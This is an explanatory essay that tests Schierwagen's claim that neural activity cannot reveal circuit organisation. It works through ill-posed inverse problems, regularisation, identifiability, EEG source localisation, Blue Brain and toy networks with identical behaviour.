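# Can neural activity reveal how a circuit is organised? The ill-posed inverse problem in neuroscience

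## The claim and the argument for it

The inverse problem in neuroscience is the task of inferring a neural circuit's internal organisation from records of what the circuit does. Internal organisation means which neurons connect to which, how strongly and with what sign, and the properties of each neuron. In *On Reverse Engineering in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences* (2012), Andreas Schierwagen, a computer scientist at the University of Leipzig, argued that "from observed activity or function we cannot, in principle, infer the internal organization", because many different organisations can produce the same behaviour.

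Schierwagen's paper, published in the journal *Natural Computing* that March, starts from the observation that programmes to model the brain, and to build computers on its plan, had mostly fallen short of the high hopes they began with. He lists four possible reasons: the models have the wrong parameters, they fall below some threshold of complexity, the computers are too weak, or the modellers are missing something fundamental. He says computer scientists and neuroscientists nearly always blame one of the first three, which better data and bigger machines could put right, but he thinks the fourth is the real reason. His case therefore depends on the inverse problem being insoluble in principle, because if it were merely laborious, more effort would be the right response.

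A neuron is a cell that signals electrically. When the voltage across its membrane rises far enough, it fires, sending a brief pulse called a spike down a long fibre to other neurons. A synapse is the junction where one neuron acts on another. An arriving spike pushes the receiving neuron's voltage up (excitation) or down (inhibition), and the size of the push is the strength of the connection, which changes with experience. Mouse and rat brains have roughly 10,000 times more synapses than neurons, according to Dharmendra Modha's *IBM Awarded DARPA funding via SyNAPSE Program* (2008). A circuit is any set of connected neurons that a researcher treats as one system, from a handful of cells to a whole brain region. Neurons also differ in shape and in their ion channels, the pores that control how a cell's voltage responds to input, so two circuits with identical wiring can behave differently.

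### Forward and inverse problems in a small circuit

A model that drops nearly all of this detail is enough to follow most of the dispute. It replaces the spikes of each neuron with one number that rises and falls over time:

dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ φ(xⱼ) + uᵢ(t)

Here xᵢ is the activity of neuron i, and Jᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i, positive for excitation and negative for inhibition. The function φ converts a neuron's activity into its firing rate. Theorists usually choose an S-shaped curve for φ because real neurons cannot fire arbitrarily fast. The term uᵢ is input from outside the circuit, and −xᵢ makes activity decay without input. Each neuron's activity therefore follows a weighted sum of the others' activity plus the outside input. The weights form the connectivity matrix J, which *On the synaptic matrix eigenvalues of sparsely connected neural networks*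 and similar theoretical work call the synaptic matrix. It has one entry for each ordered pair of neurons, so a circuit of 1,000 neurons has about a million entries.

Neuroscientists call this a rate model and still use it routinely. *Network reconstruction may not mean dynamics prediction* (2024) uses the same equation, without the outside input, to simulate the activity of a known "teacher" network, then fits a "student" network to that activity. Because the teacher's connections are known, researchers can compare the student's with them, which they can seldom do with a brain.

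The forward problem is to calculate a circuit's activity from its connections, the outside input and the starting activity. A computer does this by stepping the equation through time, and there is only one result. MathWorld, an online mathematics reference, defines the inverse problem as using observations to infer the values of the parameters that characterise a system. Geology has both problems. Oxford Mathematics' *I is for Inverse Problems* points out that predicting how an earthquake will spread requires knowing the properties of the rock underground. A geologist who infers those properties from the shaking is solving the inverse problem.

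A circuit of three neurons shows where the difficulty comes from. Suppose A and B receive input only from outside the circuit, and C receives a connection of strength p from A and one of strength q from B. Let φ be the straight line φ(x) = x. Once the activity settles, C = pA + qB. The forward problem is to calculate the activity from the connections and the outside input, and here it has one answer. If p = 2 and q = 1, and the outside input holds A at 1 and B at 2, C settles at 4.

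If p and q are unknown, the recorded activity (A = 1, B = 2, C = 4) shows only that p + 2q = 4. The true values satisfy this equation, but so do p = 4 and q = 0, where B has no connection to C; p = 0 and q = 2, where A has no connection to C; and p = 6 and q = −1, where B inhibits C. These circuits differ anatomically, but they cannot be distinguished from this recording.

A second recording may identify the circuit. With A at 2 and B at 1, the true circuit gives C = 5, while the three alternatives give 8, 2 and 11. The two recordings together provide two equations, enough to determine the two unknowns. But if whatever drives A and B in nature always drives B exactly twice as hard, even years of data will only repeat the first equation. The circuit is the same in both cases, so whether this inverse problem has a unique answer depends on what the observer gets to see.

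MathWorld gives two reasons why inverse problems can be difficult. Different parameter values may fit the same data, or the space of possible values may be too large to search. Only the first reason could support a claim about what is impossible in principle. Schierwagen's opponents expect computing power to remove obstacles like the second.

### The argument in steps

Schierwagen sets out a method for reverse-engineering the cortex, the outer sheet of the mammalian brain, before turning to the inverse problem in the second half of the paper. The researcher starts with a mental capacity, such as vision, and breaks it into simple computations. The researcher then breaks the tissue into anatomical units and looks for evidence that the units perform the computations. In the last step, synthesis, the researcher builds a model out of the units and checks whether the capacity appears. Modellers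 hope to use theory at this stage to work out which arrangement of model neurons could have generated a given behaviour of the network. Schierwagen calls this task an ill-posed inverse problem.

He spends only a few sentences on it. He remarks that lack of space rules out the extended discussion that synthesis deserves. The passage appeals to "findings in complexity or nonlinear science" without citing any, and a footnote defines "ill-posed". There is no derivation. The numbered version below is therefore a reconstruction, which joins this passage to the conclusions around it:

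1. Learning a circuit's organisation from its activity is an inverse problem.
2. This inverse problem is ill-posed, because different organisations give the same activity.
3. An ill-posed problem cannot be solved in principle.
4. So activity does not reveal organisation.
5. So projects to reverse-engineer the brain, and machines copied from it, rest on a false presupposition.

Premise 1 is close to a definition, but it leaves out ways to learn how a circuit is organised other than from its activity. An anatomist who traces a fibre under a microscope, for example, learns about a connection without solving an inverse problem of this kind.

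Premise 3 looks much too strong. Schierwagen first writes that the problem is "hard because of its ill-posedness", then moves to "cannot, in principle" in the next sentence. In a footnote, he defines a problem as ill-posed if it has no solution, more than one solution, or a solution that depends discontinuously on the data. We can still learn a good deal about a problem that meets this definition. In the three-neuron circuit, the single recording leaves p and q undetermined, but it establishes that p + 2q = 4, which rules out every circuit with a different sum.

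The argument is also inconsistent about what is observed. Schierwagen's conclusion concerns "activity or function", but he supports it by saying that different organisations can produce the same *behaviour*, meaning the output of the whole system. Behaviour provides much less information than the activity of every neuron. Many circuits could plausibly make an animal walk in the same way, but this leaves open whether many circuits could also match the activity of every neuron while it walks. Schierwagen needs this stronger claim for his conclusion to cover activity, and he offers no separate argument for it.

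The step from 4 to 5 is the loosest. The phrase "false presuppositions" appears in the paragraph after the inverse problem, where it refers to a failed theory about repeating units in the cortex. To get from the inverse problem to the failure of actual projects, the argument also needs the premise that those projects inferred their circuits from activity. Whether they did can be checked against the record.

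### What the observer gets to see

The claim in premise 2 differs for each kind of observation. The three-neuron circuit can illustrate every version if B is normally twice as active as A and the observer knows that the straight-line model is correct.

| What the observer has | In the three-neuron circuit | What still fits the data |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only | The output of C in response to the outside input | Any circuit with the same response, including circuits with more or fewer neurons |
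| Activity of some neurons | A and C, with B hidden; C is always four times A | Any value of p, if a hidden neuron makes up the difference |
| Activity of all neurons | A, B and C | Every p and q with p + 2q = 4; only the true pair once A and B vary separately |
| Activity of all neurons under chosen stimulation | Raising A alone by 1 raises C by 2 | Only p = 2 and q = 1 |
| A wiring diagram as well as any of these | Both connections onto C exist | Neither p nor q can be zero; the diagram alone does not give strengths |

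Premise 2 is well supported when behaviour is the only evidence. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) connected the wiring diagram of a nematode worm to a simulated fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate between the two. The simulated fly walked very realistically, even though no real fly has that circuit. Schierwagen could also point to a neuroscience paper he cites, *On the precarious path of reverse neuro-engineering* (2009), in which Marom, Meir and colleagues showed that reverse-engineering a neural system whose mechanism is already known can lead to a "perfectly valid but wrong" conclusion about its design.

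The premise can be false when every neuron is recorded. *Connectivity from activity in spiking neural networks* (2026) proves this for large networks of spiking neurons. The data are the spike covariances, which measure how the firing of each pair of neurons varies together, at every frequency. The proof assumes that signals take some time to cross a synapse, that the network is stable, and that each neuron's own random fluctuations are independent of every other neuron's. Under those conditions, only one matrix of effective interactions between neurons fits the covariances. The covariances don't determine a neuron's connection to itself, because a change in that connection can be offset by a change in the size of the neuron's own fluctuations.

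That theorem is a direct counterexample to premise 2 if the premise is meant to cover all circuits and all recordings. However, it does not give the anatomy. Schuecker, Schmidt and colleagues (2017), in *Fundamental Activity Constraints Lead to Specific Interpretations of the Connectome*, mention an earlier result of the same type, a one-to-one mapping between correlations and effective connectivity under certain conditions. They note that effective connectivity depends on both the network's activity and its structure. Inferring synaptic strengths from effective connectivity also requires a model of the neurons.

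How well connections can be inferred also depends on what the circuit is doing. *Regime-dependent reconstruction of structural connectivity* (2026) builds on earlier findings that bursts of firing across a whole network can badly impair attempts to infer its connections, and that the quieter activity between bursts is more informative. The study simulates networks whose wiring is fully known, across a broad range of excitatory strengths and background noise, and compares the inferred connections with the real ones. The three-neuron circuit suggests why bursts would do harm. When the activity of all the neurons rises and falls together, the observer sees only a relation like B = 2A, and each new observation gives the same equation.

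### Blue Brain, SyNAPSE and the cortical column

Schierwagen was writing against two projects of the day and against the idea he thought they both relied on, which is that the cortex consists of one small unit repeated many times. Each unit, or column, would have the same basic wiring and perform a similar computation on its input. If that were true, a scientist who understood one column would have gone a long way towards understanding the cortex.

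His case against the column is empirical. Neuron types and densities per column had been found to vary across species. Nobody had found the microcircuit that computes a particular building-block function, or a genetic mechanism that specifies how to construct a column. Columns appear in many species but not all, and he suggests that they may be by-products of evolution with no function of their own. None of this bears on ill-posedness, because the column theory could be true or false regardless of how many connections recordings can reveal.

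The Blue Brain Project began in July 2005 as a joint venture of IBM and the Brain Mind Institute in Lausanne. A conference poster from the project, *The Blue Brain Project: building the neocortical column* (2007), describes it as "an attempt to reverse-engineer and model the neocortical column", so Schierwagen's description of the project as reverse engineering matches its own. In *The Blue Brain Project* (2006), the project's founder, Henry Markram, set out the plan for a first model of about 10,000 neurons from the cortex of a two-week-old rat, in a cylinder half a millimetre across and a millimetre and a half high.

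The model computed a circuit's activity from its organisation, which is a forward problem, whereas Schierwagen criticises attempts to solve the inverse problem. Markram's laboratory had spent ten years recording from thousands of individual neurons and their synapses in slices of rat brain. The modellers copied the shapes of real cells, placed them in layers in the measured proportions, and adjusted their positions until the contacts between fibres matched the experimental statistics. They then turned a share of those contacts into synapses, using the measured probabilities that one type of cell connects to another. Markram had already accepted Schierwagen's main point, but drew the opposite lesson from it. He wrote that simplified networks are hard to interpret because there are "always many ways to engineer a function", and gave this as his reason for measuring the parts.

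The inverse problem returns when modellers use activity to fill gaps in the measurements. Blue Brain's software did this even for single cells, adjusting the ion channels until the model neuron's electrical behaviour matched a recorded type. The gaps are larger for whole networks. Schuecker and colleagues observe that any model of a neural network is underdetermined, since no available technique measures precise synaptic strengths for entire populations, and that modellers usually tune the unknown parameters by hand until the activity looks satisfactory.

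Schuecker and colleagues' own example was a model of the visual areas of macaque cortex. In its original form, many neuron populations in the deep layers were nearly silent, and raising the external input to those layers by a few per cent pushed the whole model into unrealistically high firing. They used a simplified theory of the network to work backwards from the desired activity to the connections that would have to change, and found that small changes were enough. They concluded that anatomy does not uniquely determine dynamics but that "dynamical observations help constrain the underlying anatomy". This is much weaker than saying that activity can reveal the full anatomy, but it still goes much further than Schierwagen's conclusion allows.

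Blue Brain ran until the end of 2024. In its closing statement, *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished*, the project says that its models of mouse brain tissue capture average information about neurons and their connections, and are "not exact digital twins of a specific brain". Such models are a weaker result than the organisation of any one circuit, but the modellers could build them without first solving the inverse problem for an individual animal.

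SyNAPSE was a programme of DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, to build electronics modelled on the brain. Modha, who led IBM's team, wrote in 2008 that "reverse engineering the computational function of the brain" was perhaps the cheapest and quickest way to engineer computers with the mind's versatility. Six years later the programme produced TrueNorth, a chip with one million artificial neurons and 256 million synapses on 4,096 identical cores. In *One Giant Leap for the SyNAPSE Team, One Small Step for Mankind* (2014), Modha wrote that the hypothesis of repeating cortical microcircuits had inspired the core, and added that "we have not built the brain, or any brain". DARPA's *SyNAPSE Program Develops Advanced Brain-Inspired Chip* (2014) presents the chip chiefly as a way to save power. A chip can save power whether or not the cortex has columns, so a false presupposition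 about the brain did not make the device a failure, though it would have done more damage to the 2008 ambition of matching the mind's versatility.

The philosopher Marcin Miłkowski (2013), in *Reverse Engineering in Cognitive Science*, called Schierwagen's arguments "pretty weak". He objected that Schierwagen generalises from unsound attempts to simulate the cortical column to the failure of all reverse engineering. He also rejected the paper's separate argument that brains are too integrated to be understood part by part. The objection about generalising is fair where Schierwagen argues from the column. But Miłkowski's criticism does not address the inverse problem, which does not depend on how well anybody simulated a column and is the more interesting part of the paper.

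Researchers still use reverse engineering. In *Modern Alchemy*, Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij (2025), who are critics of the method, list dozens of works that treat it as a way to study the mind or brain, many of them recent and several based on deep neural networks. In November 2026, The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* reported on a new effort to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists plan to collect over five years, amid doubts about whether it is feasible or useful. Schierwagen's argument applies more directly to a trained model than to Blue Brain's column, because fitting parameters to data is itself an inverse problem.

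## What ill-posed means

Schierwagen's footnote gives a standard definition of "ill-posed", which goes back to the French mathematician Jacques Hadamard. He introduced the opposite notion, the well-posed problem, in a 1902 paper on the equations of physics. According to *Inverse Problems in Classical and Quantum Physics* (2009), Richard Courant later gave the complete definition with its three conditions.

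Let θ stand for a circuit's organisation, y for the data, and F for the forward model, which gives the data that any organisation would produce. The inverse problem is to solve F(θ) = y for θ. It is well-posed if it meets three conditions:

- Existence: for every possible y, at least one θ solves the equation.
- Uniqueness: for every possible y, at most one θ solves it.
- Stability: θ changes continuously with y, so the error in θ shrinks to nothing as the error in y does.

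A problem that fails any of these conditions is ill-posed. The term therefore covers several different difficulties, and what a researcher can do depends on which condition fails.

### How each condition can fail for a circuit

A neuron's response r might be the weighted sum of two inputs, a and b, so that r = w₁a + w₂b, where the weights w₁ and w₂ are the connection strengths. A researcher sets the inputs to (1, 0), then (0, 1), then (1, 1), and reads responses of 2, 1 and 3.1. The first two readings require weights of 2 and 1, which would give a response of 3 on the last trial. No pair of weights fits all three readings, so the problem fails the existence condition.

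Noise alone can leave the problem without a solution, as Schönlieb and Shumaylov (2025) explain in *Data-driven approaches to inverse problems*. A missing solution can also mean that the model is wrong, which is how *Toward Well-Posed Problems in the Social Sciences* (2026) interprets it. For example, this neuron may not simply add its inputs. The usual fix is to choose the weights with the smallest total squared error. Here those weights are about (2.03, 1.03), and their predictions differ from each reading by about 0.03.

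Uniqueness fails when different circuits give the same data, as in the three-neuron circuit, where a single recording showed only that p + 2q = 4. Schierwagen is referring to this failure.

Stability can fail even when a problem has exactly one solution. Suppose a researcher knows every connection in the rate model and wants to find the outside input that neuron i received. Rearranging the model's equation gives uᵢ = dxᵢ/dt + xᵢ − Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ φ(xⱼ), so the researcher needs dxᵢ/dt, the slope of the recorded activity. *Introduction to Regularization and Learning Methods for Inverse Problems* (2025) uses differentiation as its example of an unstable inverse problem. If the recording contains a ripple of height δ that repeats k times a second, the error in the slope reaches 2πkδ. A ripple of height 0.001 at 1,000 cycles a second produces an error of about 6.3, and a ripple a thousand times smaller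 produces the same error if it is a thousand times faster. Better equipment therefore cannot limit the error unless the researcher also has reason to rule out very fast ripples.

The organisation itself can be unstable in this way if it has infinitely many unknowns. *Average synaptic activity and neural networks topology* (2013) uses the overall activity of a simulated network to infer how many incoming connections its neurons have. In that model, neurons with the same number of incoming connections behave alike, so the overall activity is an average over groups of neurons, and the unknown is the share of neurons in each group. Averaging smooths out rapid ups and downs in the shares from group to group, so two sets of shares that differ only in this way can give almost the same overall activity.

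Luiken (2016) faced a similar ill-posed problem in *Solution techniques for inverse problems in neural field theory*. Neural field models treat brain tissue as continuous, so they describe its connections with a function instead of a finite table. One remedy Luiken found was to combine recordings of qualitatively different activity.

### Two weights and a bad pair of trials

In *What can be estimated?*, Maclaren and Nicholson (2019) note that linear problems with a finite number of weights are all formally stable. They add that some are so sensitive to error that this stability helps little in practice. Mathematicians call this sensitivity ill-conditioning. The two-input neuron shows how ill-conditioning differs from non-uniqueness.

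Suppose the inputs are always (1, 1) and the response is 2. Then w₁ + w₂ = 2, and every pair of weights with that sum fits, including (1, 1), (0, 2) and (5, −3).

A second trial, with inputs (1, 1.001) and a response of 2.001, determines the weights. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 0.001 × w₂ = 0.001, so the only weights that fit are (1, 1). But if the meter shows 2.002, an error of one part in 2,000, the same subtraction gives w₂ = 2 and the weights become (0, 2). The inferred circuit has then lost one connection, and the other has doubled in strength.

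This second problem is formally well-posed. Any two readings have exactly one solution, and it changes continuously with them, because the error in each weight is about 1,000 times the error in the second reading and vanishes along with it. The factor of 1,000 is still a problem. For linear problems in general, Maclaren and Nicholson state that the proportional error in the answer is at most the proportional error in the data multiplied by a quantity called the condition number. The condition number for these two trials is about 4,000, because raising one weight and lowering the other by nearly the same amount hardly changes either response, while raising both weights changes the responses a great deal.

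A researcher can counter ill-conditioning without assuming anything new about the weights. If the errors are independent from one repeat to the next, averaging 10,000 repeats of each trial makes them a hundred times smaller. Changing the inputs takes much less work. With inputs of (1, 1) and (1, 2), an error of 0.001 in the second reading shifts each weight by only 0.001.

### Regularisation

Regularisation replaces an ill-posed problem with a well-posed one whose answer should be close to the truth. The classic method, which the mathematician Andrey Tikhonov helped to pioneer in the 1960s, adds a penalty for implausible answers. If the inputs are always (1, 1) and the penalty is on large weights, the method picks the weights that minimise

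(w₁ + w₂ − 2)² + α(w₁² + w₂²)

The first term measures how badly the weights fit the response, and the positive number α sets the strength of the penalty. The minimum is at w₁ = w₂ = 2/(2 + α). With α = 0.1 both weights are about 0.95, and as α shrinks towards zero they approach (1, 1). The pair (1, 1) has the smallest sum of squares of all pairs that add to 2. Its sum of squares is 2, compared with 4 for (0, 2).

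The new problem has exactly one solution, and the solution is stable. But the data fit (1, 1) no better than other weights that produce the same response, and the method returns (1, 1) only because of the added assumption. If the true weights are (0, 2), the response is still 2 and the method still returns (1, 1), however long the experiment runs. With a penalty that counts the first weight four times as heavily, 4w₁² + w₂², the same data would have given (0.4, 1.6).

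Schönlieb and Shumaylov state a theorem for this case. As the noise and α shrink to zero together at a suitable rate, the regularised answer converges to the solution with the smallest penalty among all those that fit the noise-free data. They interpret this to mean that the "solution is close to the original", but that follows only if the original is at or near the smallest-penalty solution, which the theorem does not establish.

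The same penalty helps more in the ill-conditioned case. With both trials and α = 0.001, a reading of 2.001 gives weights of about (0.9995, 1.0000), and a reading of 2.002 gives about (0.9995, 1.0005), so a small change in the reading no longer causes a large change in the weights. But if the true weights are (0, 2) and the reading of 2.002 was accurate, the unregularised calculation is right and the regularised one is badly wrong.

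Bayesian methods express the assumption as a prior, a probability distribution over the weights before the experiment. Suppose the prior for each weight is a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the noise is also bell-shaped. The most probable weights after the experiment are then the same as Tikhonov's, with α equal to the variance of the noise. The Bayesian answer also includes a spread. When the noise is negligible, a response of 2 fixes the sum of the weights, but their difference has the same distribution as before the experiment. Each weight then has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 0.7, so (0, 2) remains quite plausible. This seems more honest than reporting only (1, 1), although the width of the spread still comes from the prior.

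Picking the smallest weights that fit can even create an instability. Suppose the true inputs are (1, 1) on both trials and both responses are 2. The smallest weights that fit are then (1, 1). If the researcher mismeasures the second pair of inputs as (1, 1.000001), the only exact fit is (2, 0), and a smaller mismeasurement causes the same jump. Maclaren and Nicholson's guarantee of stability does not cover this case, because it assumes the inputs are known exactly.

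Leonov and Lukyanenko (2026), in *What Inverse Problems Can Be Solved Using Neural Networks?*, classify such systems as ill-posed problems with finitely many unknowns. They cite Bakushinsky's veto, a theorem stating that no method can guarantee a stable answer to an ill-posed problem unless it explicitly uses the size of the errors. A researcher who knows that the inputs are accurate only to 0.001 can treat 1.000001 as 1, which returns the answer to (1, 1).

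### Ideas that resemble ill-posedness

The concept closest to ill-posedness is non-identifiability. A quantity is identifiable if an unlimited amount of a given kind of data would determine it uniquely within a given class of models. Maclaren and Nicholson point out that this is only Hadamard's uniqueness condition, and that an identifiable quantity can still be impossible to estimate because it is unstable. One of their examples is the average of an otherwise unknown probability distribution. The average is identifiable because a distribution has at most one. But adding a one-in-a-million chance of drawing the value one trillion raises the average by about a million, and a sample of ordinary size would probably not include that value.

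Modellers call a parameter structurally non-identifiable if even perfect, unlimited data from the experiment could not determine its value, as with the two weights when the inputs are always (1, 1). They call it practically non-identifiable if such data would determine its value but the noisy data actually available leave a wide range of possible values. This happens with the weights when the inputs are (1, 1) and (1, 1.001) and the meter is accurate only to 0.001. Schierwagen's "in principle" requires structural non-identifiability. Even then, some quantities may be identifiable, as the sum of the weights is when the inputs are always (1, 1).

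Biologists call circuits degenerate when they produce the same output with different components or connections. Degeneracy is a property of the circuits themselves, whereas non-identifiability concerns what an observer can infer about them. If a researcher records only the output, degeneracy makes the inverse problem non-unique, but also recording from inside the circuits may distinguish them. An inverse problem can be non-unique even without degeneracy in nature, because the other circuits that fit the data may not exist in any animal.

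Philosophers of science who follow Pierre Duhem and W. V. O. Quine argue that evidence underdetermines theory, meaning that rival theories can fit the same evidence. This thesis is broader than ill-posedness. Solving an inverse problem means finding the values inside an assumed forward model, while a philosopher can also question why the response should be a weighted sum. A neuron that multiplies its two inputs and doubles the result also responds to (1, 1) with 2. In the strongest versions of the thesis, rival theories can fit all possible evidence. Schierwagen's conclusion resembles these versions, but he supports it only by arguing that different organisations can produce the same behaviour, and a further experiment might distinguish them.

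A class of yes-or-no questions is undecidable if no algorithm answers every question in it correctly, even with complete information about each case. The difficulty with the two-input neuron is instead a lack of information. A computer can easily describe every solution, as w₁ + w₂ = 2, but it cannot determine which one is real.

Mathematicians do not agree that non-uniqueness makes a problem ill-posed. *On ill-posedness concepts, stable solvability and saturation* (2017) describes an alternative definition for linear problems, due to Nashed, that depends on stability and allows a well-posed problem to have many solutions. By that definition, finding the weights of the neuron whose inputs are always (1, 1) is a well-posed problem, even though the weights are still unknown. We therefore learn very little from showing that a problem is ill-posed or well-posed unless we know which condition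 was tested.

### Testing premise 3 on medical imaging

Premise 3 in the reconstruction of Schierwagen's argument is that an ill-posed problem is unsolvable in principle. Hadamard similarly concluded that only problems motivated by physical reality are well-posed, which would make ill-posed problems little more than mathematical curiosities.

A computed tomography (CT) scanner measures how much X-rays weaken along many lines through the body, and a computer uses those measurements to reconstruct an image of the inside. Schönlieb and Shumaylov explain that this calculation is unstable because finer details register more weakly in the measurements, so recovering them also magnifies the noise. By their formula, detail 100 times finer registers ten times more weakly. The problem is therefore ill-posed by Hadamard's definition, yet hospitals solve it well enough every day to base treatment on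 the results.

CT is a counterexample to premise 3 as it stands, but a defender of Schierwagen could reply that his argument depends on non-uniqueness and that instability is a less serious problem. Electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages from electrodes on the scalp, is a better test. Researchers use these voltages to estimate where in the brain the underlying currents flow. This locates activity rather than wiring, but the inference has the same form. Lee and Eom (2026), in *From EEG Source Localization to Brain Network Analysis*, write the forward problem as V = LJ + ε, where V is the scalp voltages, J the unknown currents, ε the noise, and L a matrix that describes how currents at each place in the head affect each electrode. For a given model of the head, any set of currents produces a single pattern of voltages, but infinitely many sets of currents produce nearly the same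 pattern.

Part of the reason is that there are far more unknowns than measurements. With 64 electrodes and 5,000 candidate locations, each with a current that has three directional components, there are 15,000 unknowns and 64 readings at each instant. More electrodes would not make the solution unique, because some currents produce no voltage at the scalp. Grave de Peralta Menendez and Gonzalez Andino (2015), in *Electrical Neuroimaging with Irrotational Sources*, divide the current into a part that flows from sources to sinks and a part that circulates in closed loops. Only the first part contributes to the EEG. The problem is also unstable, according to *Review on solving the inverse problem in EEG source analysis*, so it fails two of Hadamard's conditions.

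Fokas, Kurylev and Marinakis, in *The Unique Determination of Neuronal Currents in the Brain via Magnetoencephalography*, trace the non-uniqueness back to Hermann von Helmholtz in 1853. They studied magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic field outside the head. Treating the head as a sphere, they split the current into an "effective" part, which the field determines uniquely, and a "silent" part, about which the field carries no information. The silent part includes all current flowing directly towards or away from the centre of the head.

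The two-input neuron has the same structure. When the inputs are always (1, 1), the sum of the weights is the effective part and their difference is the silent part. Fokas and colleagues also proved that the current is unique if we assume it has the least possible energy. This assumption sets the silent part of the current to zero, just as the smallest-weights rule sets the difference between the weights to zero by choosing (1, 1).

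EEG researchers choose among several such assumptions. One is that a few small, concentrated sources account for the voltages. Each source then has only six unknowns (three for position, two for direction and one for strength), and a computer searches for the values that best fit the voltages. Lee and Eom say researchers have widely used this method for sources that really are concentrated, such as the places where epileptic seizures begin. It works poorly when activity is spread across the cortex. Another method, minimum-norm estimation, allows activity everywhere and chooses the pattern with the least overall power. It tends to place activity too near the surface of the brain unless the researcher corrects for depth, because a shallow source needs less power than a deep one to produce the same voltage. Methods that assume neighbouring locations have similar activity can merge two separate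 sources into one.

The EEG problem lacks a unique solution, but people use the solutions anyway. This widespread use does not show that premise 3 is false, because it does not show that the answers are right. Lee and Eom report that the choice of head model, algorithm, software and settings can change the estimated sources substantially, and they call for tests against simulations, physical models of the head and other kinds of imaging. Similarly, Schönlieb and Shumaylov show that when a CT scanner can view the body from only a limited range of angles, a reconstruction method learned entirely from data can "hallucinate" features while scoring better on standard measures of image quality.

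The best defence of premise 3 is that regularisation replaces the original problem instead of solving it, using an assumption to supply whatever the data lack. This is correct for non-unique problems, so a researcher who regularises a model of a circuit and gets a single wiring pattern has not thereby discovered the wiring. Training a neural network to do the inference does not avoid the difficulty either. Leonov and Lukyanenko prove that, under mild conditions, standard networks can solve an inverse problem to any desired accuracy only if it is "conditionally well-posed", meaning that it becomes stable once the possible answers are restricted to a particular set.

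But some assumptions have more support than others. A preference for small weights is just a convenience. If an anatomist has looked at the neuron and found no connection from the first input, then w₁ = 0 is a finding, and combining it with w₁ + w₂ = 2 gives the correct answer, (0, 2). Knowing only that both connections are excitatory also helps, because neither weight can then be negative, so each lies between 0 and 2. Some assumption is always needed, since even w₁ + w₂ = 2 depends on the neuron adding its inputs. If "cannot, in principle" only means that nobody can infer a circuit from activity without assumptions, then it is true, but inferring temperature from a thermometer reading requires assumptions too.

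### What "in principle" can mean

Identifiability provides a way to state the claim precisely. Let M be a class of models, D(m) the complete data that an experiment would yield if model m were true, and q(m) the quantity of interest, such as the strength of one connection. Maclaren and Nicholson give the standard definition, under which q is identifiable if, for any two models m₁ and m₂ in the class,

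D(m₁) = D(m₂) implies q(m₁) = q(m₂)

Finding two models in the class that yield the same complete data but differ in q proves that nobody can infer q, even in principle. The proof holds only for that class and that kind of data. Such a pair is easier to find in a larger class and harder to find with richer data. For the two-input neuron, (1, 1) and (0, 2) are such a pair if the inputs are always equal. If the inputs vary separately and the model is right, no such pair exists. If the class also allows a hidden input that rises and falls with the first one, such pairs exist again, because the hidden input could account for some or all of the first one's apparent effect.

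Schierwagen does not specify a class or a kind of data. Adding "in principle" to a result about behaviour does not extend it to recordings of every neuron. For those recordings, the theorem on spiking networks can give the opposite result.

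## Inferring a mechanism from behaviour

Someone observing only a system's behaviour can choose its inputs and record its outputs, but cannot look inside it. Inferring the mechanism can then fail in two ways. A finite number of trials may not establish how the system responds to every input, and even a complete list of its responses may fit more than one mechanism.

### Moore's sealed machine

Edward Moore, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, studied the limits of finite experiments in "Gedanken-experiments on sequential machines" (1956). Each of his machines has a finite number of internal states. At each step the experimenter supplies an input, the machine moves to a state that depends on its old state and the input, and it displays an output that depends on its state. Moore proved that for any such machine and any finite experiment on it, another machine would have given the same results,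 even though some further experiment would distinguish the two. This holds even if the experimenter has several identical copies of the machine.

The proof shows how to build the other machine. Suppose a sealed box has a button and a lamp, and each press switches the lamp on or off. The box needs only two internal states to do this. An experimenter presses the button 1,000 times and sees the lamp alternate. A box with 1,001 states could produce the same result by counting the presses as it alternates the lamp, then stop responding after press 1,000. The two boxes would first differ at press 1,001. The same method works for any machine and any experiment of k steps. The second machine keeps track of the original's state and the number of steps so far, and behaves differently from the original after step k.

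The recipe fails if the number of states is limited. If the box has at most N states and the experimenter can reset it, trying every sequence of 2N inputs is enough to predict its response to any longer sequence. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Automata, experiments with*, if there is no limit on states, no algorithm can decipher every such machine, though a great part of them can be deciphered. A brain has a limited number of neurons, so its states are limited too, but the limit is far too high to be useful. Even 100 neurons that are each on or off have about 10³⁰ joint states, so guaranteeing the prediction would require input sequences of more than 10³⁰ steps.

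Moore's theorem supports Schierwagen's argument less than it may seem to. The rival machine eventually behaves differently, so the theorem is about predicting behaviour from a finite sample. A similar difficulty affects any general law that scientists infer from observations. The theorem also allows partial knowledge. If a lamp goes on and off, the box must have at least two states, although no finite experiment can prove that it has only two.

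### Two networks with the same behaviour

Schierwagen's argument requires different mechanisms that produce the same behaviour. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) constructed a very small example with two networks, each made of four on/off units that all update at once.

In the parity network, each unit receives input from the other three and turns on if an odd number of them are on. The units follow this rule with probabilities of 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 and 0.85. The network is recurrent, meaning that a unit's activity can feed back to that unit. The other network is a feed-forward chain, where influence travels in only one direction. Unit 1 receives no connections and is on or off with equal probability unless the experimenter sets it. Each later unit copies the one before it with a probability of about 0.697.

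The experimenter sets unit 1 as the input and reads the output two updates later, from unit 1 of the parity network or unit 3 of the chain. In both networks the output matches the input with probability 0.5776, whatever the starting states of the other units, so the two distributions of results are identical.

The algebra behind this is short. Let s = −1 stand for a unit that is on and s = +1 for one that is off. The parity rule then becomes multiplication, and without mistakes the first update gives

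s₂′ = s₁s₃s₄,  s₃′ = s₁s₂s₄,  s₄′ = s₁s₂s₃

At the second update, unit 1 takes the product of these three values, which is s₁³s₂²s₃²s₄². The square of +1 or −1 is always 1, so the influence of the other units cancels out and the product equals s₁. The output is therefore a copy of the input.

A mistake multiplies a unit's value by −1. If a unit is right with probability p, its average multiplier is 2p − 1, or 0.56, 0.60, 0.66 and 0.70 for the four units. Each unit affects the output once, so the overall average multiplier is the product of these four numbers, about 0.155. The chain has two copying steps between input and output, each with an average multiplier of about 0.394, so its overall average is also about 0.155. In both cases, the output matches the input with probability (1 + 0.155)/2, or about 0.578.

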